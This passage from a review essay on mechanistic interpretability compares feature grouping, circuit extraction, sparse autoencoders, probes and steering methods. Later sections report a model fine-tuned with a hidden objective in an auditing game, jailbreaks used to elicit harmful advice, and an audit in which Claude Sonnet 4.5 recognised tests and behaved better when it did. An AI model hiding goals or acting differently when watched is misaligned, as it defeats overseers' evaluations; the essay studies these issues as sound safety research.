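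Patel and colleagues also compared automatic groups of features with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read the description of a group and picked which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. This shows the automatic groups are coherent, but a coherent group may not correspond to a real step in the computation. On arithmetic questions, the automatic labels were too vague to show structure that earlier researchers had found.

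One reason may be that GPT-5 mini received no information about a feature's layer or its connections to other features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) groups neurons by how they are connected. It calculates how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then compares both sets of numbers for every pair of neurons and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore need to be similar in both respects to be grouped together.

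A language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from the description. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit of Llama 3.1 8B, automatic descriptions led to about as accurate predictions as human ones for inputs, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for harmful medical advice the model gave in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

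Automation also lets researchers look for computations they did not already suspect. Patel and colleagues processed 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A language model selected ten for people to read, and two of those were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was representing a river before it named one. The yield was low, but annotating all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

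### Can anyone read a graph with 347 nodes?

Even cheap annotation may not help if the graphs become too complicated to read. In a January 2026 preprint, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha extracted circuits for modular addition from models of very different sizes. The last column shows the circuit's accuracy as a share of the full model's.

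| Model | Nodes | Connections | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49 | 341 | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 91% |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 87% |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 82% |

The largest model has about 600 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its circuit has only seven times as many nodes and 26 times as many connections. Circuits for other tasks were larger. The circuit for a test of common sense in Llama-7B had 734 nodes and kept only 74% of the accuracy. Uddin and colleagues concede that their 347-node circuit "may exceed human interpretability limits", which would defeat the purpose of extracting it.

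These figures need independent confirmation. The method leaves out attention, and its features don't explain 15% to 20% of the variation in the activations. The preprint is also inconsistent, since its abstract gives 91% for circuits of up to 347 nodes but its results give 82% for the largest.

A graph of this size may still be readable. The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues interpret also have hundreds of nodes, and grouping makes them manageable. On graphs with about 585 features, Patel and colleagues' method sorted an average of 208 into about eight groups. A person can easily read eight labels, but well over half the features are in no group, and the labels hide any differences between features in the same group.

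### One synonym can change the features

A readable graph is useful only if the replacement network works like the original model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September, tested how much its most active features change when someone rewords the input. They used sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five models with between about 100 million and 2 billion parameters, and compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. Their measure is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

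J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 15 features stay in the top 20 and five change, J is 15/25, or 0.6. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the nine replacement networks.

| Change to the text | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced with a synonym | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| All earlier content words replaced with synonyms | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.13 | 0.54 |

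For the single synonym, GPT-2 had both the lowest and highest scores, 0.37 with its autoencoder and 0.79 with its transcoder, so the choice of replacement network can matter a great deal. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the autoencoder was more stable, scoring 0.78 to the transcoder's 0.57.

A low score does not prove that the replacement network is wrong. If the model processes the reworded sentence differently, a faithful replacement should have different features too. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The score also counts a feature as lost when another with almost the same meaning takes its place, even though this might not change a person's interpretation.

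Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared the replacement with the model directly. For a transcoder T, they looked for the smallest number δ such that

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

for every activation vector h in a region that includes the reworded sentences. The left-hand side is the largest error in any single component of the output. Searching for bad cases shows that δ must be at least a certain size, and a formal proof shows that it need not exceed another. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements became less faithful there.

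They then retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder to reduce its worst-case error. The proven limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9. Yet they could guarantee survival under rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2's own instability is a reasonable explanation. Another factor may be that the guarantee has to cover every point in the region, including many that don't correspond to any sentence.

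Heap and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on models with random weights get similar interpretability scores to those trained on real models. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different features.

Attribution graphs are partly protected against these problems. Their error terms make the replacement match the model on the prompt being studied, and researchers can check the result by changing features in the original model. Ladner and Althoff reply that correcting each prompt separately partly defeats the purpose, because a real mechanism should work for other inputs too. They did not test the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, so their results don't show whether those are more stable. A cautious researcher could trace several rewordings of a prompt and rely only on the steps that appear in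 all of them.

Another response is to avoid replacement networks. ADAG works with the model's own neurons. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the connections between a model's own heads and MLPs that matter for a single prompt. They found that 1.3% of the connections could recover about 60% of a model's performance on an MMLU question. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models they used, that would be about 5,000 connections.

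Wu and Barez also found a problem with the usual measure of faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers. One circuit scored 215% because it favoured the right answer more than the full model did. Their own measure counts a departure from the full model in either direction as an error, and it gave the same circuit a score of zero. Their approach avoids the doubts about the replacement network but has the same problem as the Chinchilla study, because its parts are whole heads and MLPs, and finding them does not show what information they carry.

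### Training a model with fewer connections

Researchers could instead train a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. Tracing a neuron back through two layers means following a million paths if every neuron has 1,000 inputs, but only 25 if each has five. The circuit is also part of the model itself, so researchers don't have to trust a replacement network.

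A sparse model can generally do less than an ordinary one with the same number of neurons, because a weight fixed at zero can't contribute to the computation. Uddin and colleagues describe the result as interpretable circuits "at reduced capacity", and Ladner and Althoff cite the same work when they say that tracing circuits in the model itself does not yet scale to the most capable language models.

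Studying a sparse model also isn't enough to explain an existing one, because the two might use different algorithms for the same task. The Clock and Pizza networks did, even though their designs differed much less.

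## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods

An engineer has little reason to explain part of a language model if they can get the same result by adding a sentence to the prompt, fine-tuning the model briefly or searching its training data.

### Casper's complaint

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper argues that much of the research on circuits uses examples chosen to suit its methods, studies toy tasks, requires large amounts of expert labour, and does nothing useful with the results. He thinks toy tasks let researchers avoid the hardest part, coming up with a hypothesis about what a network computes. Someone studying modular addition can guess what a correct algorithm might look like, but nobody has a comparable starting point for working out how a language model decides to refuse a request. Casper also says deep learning is the wrong tool for any problem a person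 can solve with a simple program.

Casper wants to hold every tool to the same standard, however interesting it is. He lists useful things that researchers have done without analysing circuits, and asks readers how excited they would be if circuit researchers had done them. He thinks the best test is to look for faults in systems that people already use, because a researcher can't choose which faults those systems have. He also recommends combining tools, and cites the trojan benchmark as an excellent example of several tools beating one. That evidence is weak, because the combination did not do significantly better than the best single tool.

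Casper accepts that basic research has value. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he wanted a mix of science and engineering, but that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He doubted that this alone would produce useful results, because deep learning has advanced more through experiment than through theory, and because people had been making the same case for basic science since about 2017 without, in his view, any remarkable progress.

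The best defence of toy problems is that researchers know the right answer and can check their tools against it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of the four found only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. With a real model, the researchers could have measured the variation explained but not the share of true features found. A toy problem can therefore expose a bad tool easily, even if success on one is weak evidence that the tool will work on large models.

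### Can a large model have a short explanation?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the field's goal is unattainable, in which case better benchmarks would not help. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short an explanation were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

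The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The modular addition network is much larger than the rule it carries out, so a short explanation can exist even when training hasn't found a small model. Researchers also rarely need to explain a whole model at once. They can explain how a model completes an acronym without explaining how it writes poetry.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The explanation of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads worked for the labels A to D and partly failed for other letters. An auditor cares about unusual inputs on which a model might behave dangerously, and an explanation based on ordinary inputs may not apply to the unusual ones.

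Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. For example, they cite a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. The maps barely changed when the researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. AI Frontiers describes the returns from a decade of interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". That is an overstatement, because switching off CLIP's text-reading heads did make it harder to fool, although blurring the text worked better.

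Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. But a single pattern is a very short description of a behaviour as complicated as honesty, so it could miss rare cases too.

### Detecting harmful requests

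In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a direct comparison between sparse autoencoders and a much simpler tool. They reasoned that if autoencoders would later be valuable for ambitious purposes, they should already enable something that other methods don't.

They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to recognize when a user asks for something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from other sources for testing, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

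The simple tool was a linear probe that could use all of the activations, while the other detectors could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected the feature-based detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, but a detector limited to a few features should have to use the relevant features.

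The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors using a single feature could not even fit the training prompts. Those using several features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

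Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts, which would have been easy to miss, and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the autoencoder had already made the linear probe's task fairer. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues could find such faults about as well with simpler methods. They also added autoencoders to a set of other detectors and saw no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say promising results for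 autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

Sam Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusion. He argued that even an autoencoder that divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not make a better detector, because a harmful request may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. He thinks the experiment tested whether relying on fewer concepts helps a detector generalise. If that is what it tested, the result should lower expectations for interpretability in general, not only for autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still suggests the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

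Another reader pointed out that a linear probe learns the labellers' concept of "harmful", which may differ slightly from the model's. It would be fairer to compare how well each method predicts what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This is a good suggestion, because predicting the model's behaviour is closer to the purpose of an explanation than matching people's labels is.

### Steering a model towards a concept

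*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was to steer a model to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

The test used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from a published list of labels for autoencoder features. A language model wrote examples containing each concept, and the methods that needed training received 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The test also included misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense.

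Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it:

w = average(h with concept) − average(h without concept)

To detect the concept, it calculates the dot product of w with a new activation. To steer the model, it replaces each activation h with

h + αw

where α sets the strength. The autoencoder method works in much the same way, but it uses the direction of the feature whose label names the concept.

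A language model gave each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
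|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

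LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both tasks together.

Counting words, which doesn't use the network, detected concepts far better than the autoencoder's labelled features. Wu and colleagues note that this method exploits regularities in text written by a language model, so it might do worse on other text. Using the training examples rather than the labels to choose the autoencoder's feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels probably caused much of its poor result. But better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe scored among the highest for detection and the lowest in the table for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may be useless for producing it.

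Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Its average steering score rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52 and the autoencoder's stayed at about 0.17. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the gap widened with model size, contrary to the hope that interpretability will catch up as models grow.

The results also don't favour Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, representation engineering. Its linear artificial tomography method steered slightly less well than the autoencoder.

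### Better labels for the same features

Wu and colleagues conceded that the autoencoder's labels, which a language model had written, often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to fix this with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

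With these features, the autoencoder steered Gemma 2 9B at several sites about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still worked better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, their results were about as poor as those of Wu and colleagues.

This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favors the autoencoder. LoRA was scored on the original concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested the autoencoder on common topics that their best features matched well. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, which suggests they were easier. Part of their explanation also seems mistaken, because they say the original benchmark used one steering strength for every feature, while Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

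Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend this kind of steering for practical use, and call it "*controlled* damage" to the model. They think its value is in research, because a feature's effect on what a model writes is a good test of whether the feature's label is right.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In both comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the teams in a 2025 auditing game did not. Marks and others fine-tuned a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked the teams, which had different kinds of access to the model, to identify the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders have proved useful for extracting hidden goals, among other things.

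But interpretability added less than it first appeared to. Marks says that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good alternative in the game. He concludes that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without interpretability, so interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than he had thought. The game is good evidence that autoencoders can help people discover something they were not told, but weak evidence that they help people who can already search the training data.

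Searching the data has limits. An outside auditor may have the model but not the data, and the data may not state the objective anywhere. In the game, researchers deliberately trained the objective into the model, which left evidence in the data. If a model developed an objective by itself, the data might contain no such evidence, and features inside the model could then be more useful than a search.

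### When nobody has the right examples

Linear probes, difference-in-means and fine-tuning all need examples of the concept they target. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this explains the conflicting results. They say sparse autoencoders are less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but especially powerful for discovering ones they don't. This fits DeepMind's results, in which the autoencoder did worse as a detector but revealed the question marks. A fair comparison of methods for discovery is still needed, though, and simpler methods have also found faults of that kind.

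Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He thinks most of the value comes from cases where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. Suppose a model answers questions correctly, and the developers want to know whether it reports what it believes or what it expects a person to believe. If both ways of answering give the same result on every question people can check, labelled examples can't distinguish them. But someone who could identify the two mechanisms inside the model could switch one off.

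One reader doubted that this would arise often, because a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead create better examples. That may be true of biographies, where someone can find biographies of male nurses. The argument is less convincing for questions whose answers people can't check, because nobody would know how to label the new examples. Marks accepts that SHIFT has not been shown to solve such hard cases, since deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well.

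### Judging research by proxy tasks

After the results on harmful requests, the DeepMind team gave autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of the team dropped complete reverse engineering as their main aim. Google DeepMind now recommends starting with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model where success should indicate progress on the original problem. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if those fail.

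The team regrets that in 2024 it measured autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed, because no one could tell from a better score what an autoencoder would be useful for. It also thinks complete reverse engineering is unlikely soon, because the errors in autoencoders' reconstructions show no sign of disappearing, other components can take over from one that a researcher removes, and models now work through long, multi-step tasks. It still considers reverse engineering one of several reasonable bets, as long as researchers judge it by results.

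Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a fair warning against demanding practical uses too early, but people tend to remember the basic research that succeeded and forget the much larger amount that led nowhere. The programme also allows more science than the objection implies, because a proxy task can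 be a prediction that would disprove an explanation if it failed. For example, if a single direction in a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply.

The team's main example of success is Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, which overturned the conclusion suggested by the earlier tests.

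The exact figure is less certain than the change in conclusion. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from those or from removing test awareness. In AxBench, every steering method made models worse at following instructions as its strength increased. The 8% also comes from Anthropic's own audit. Google DeepMind's researchers find it convincing, but that is not a replication of the experiment.

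The audit strongly supports working with a model's internals, but only weakly supports seeking detailed explanations of them. The direction that worked best came from comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda and colleagues say the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model and did not need a better one.
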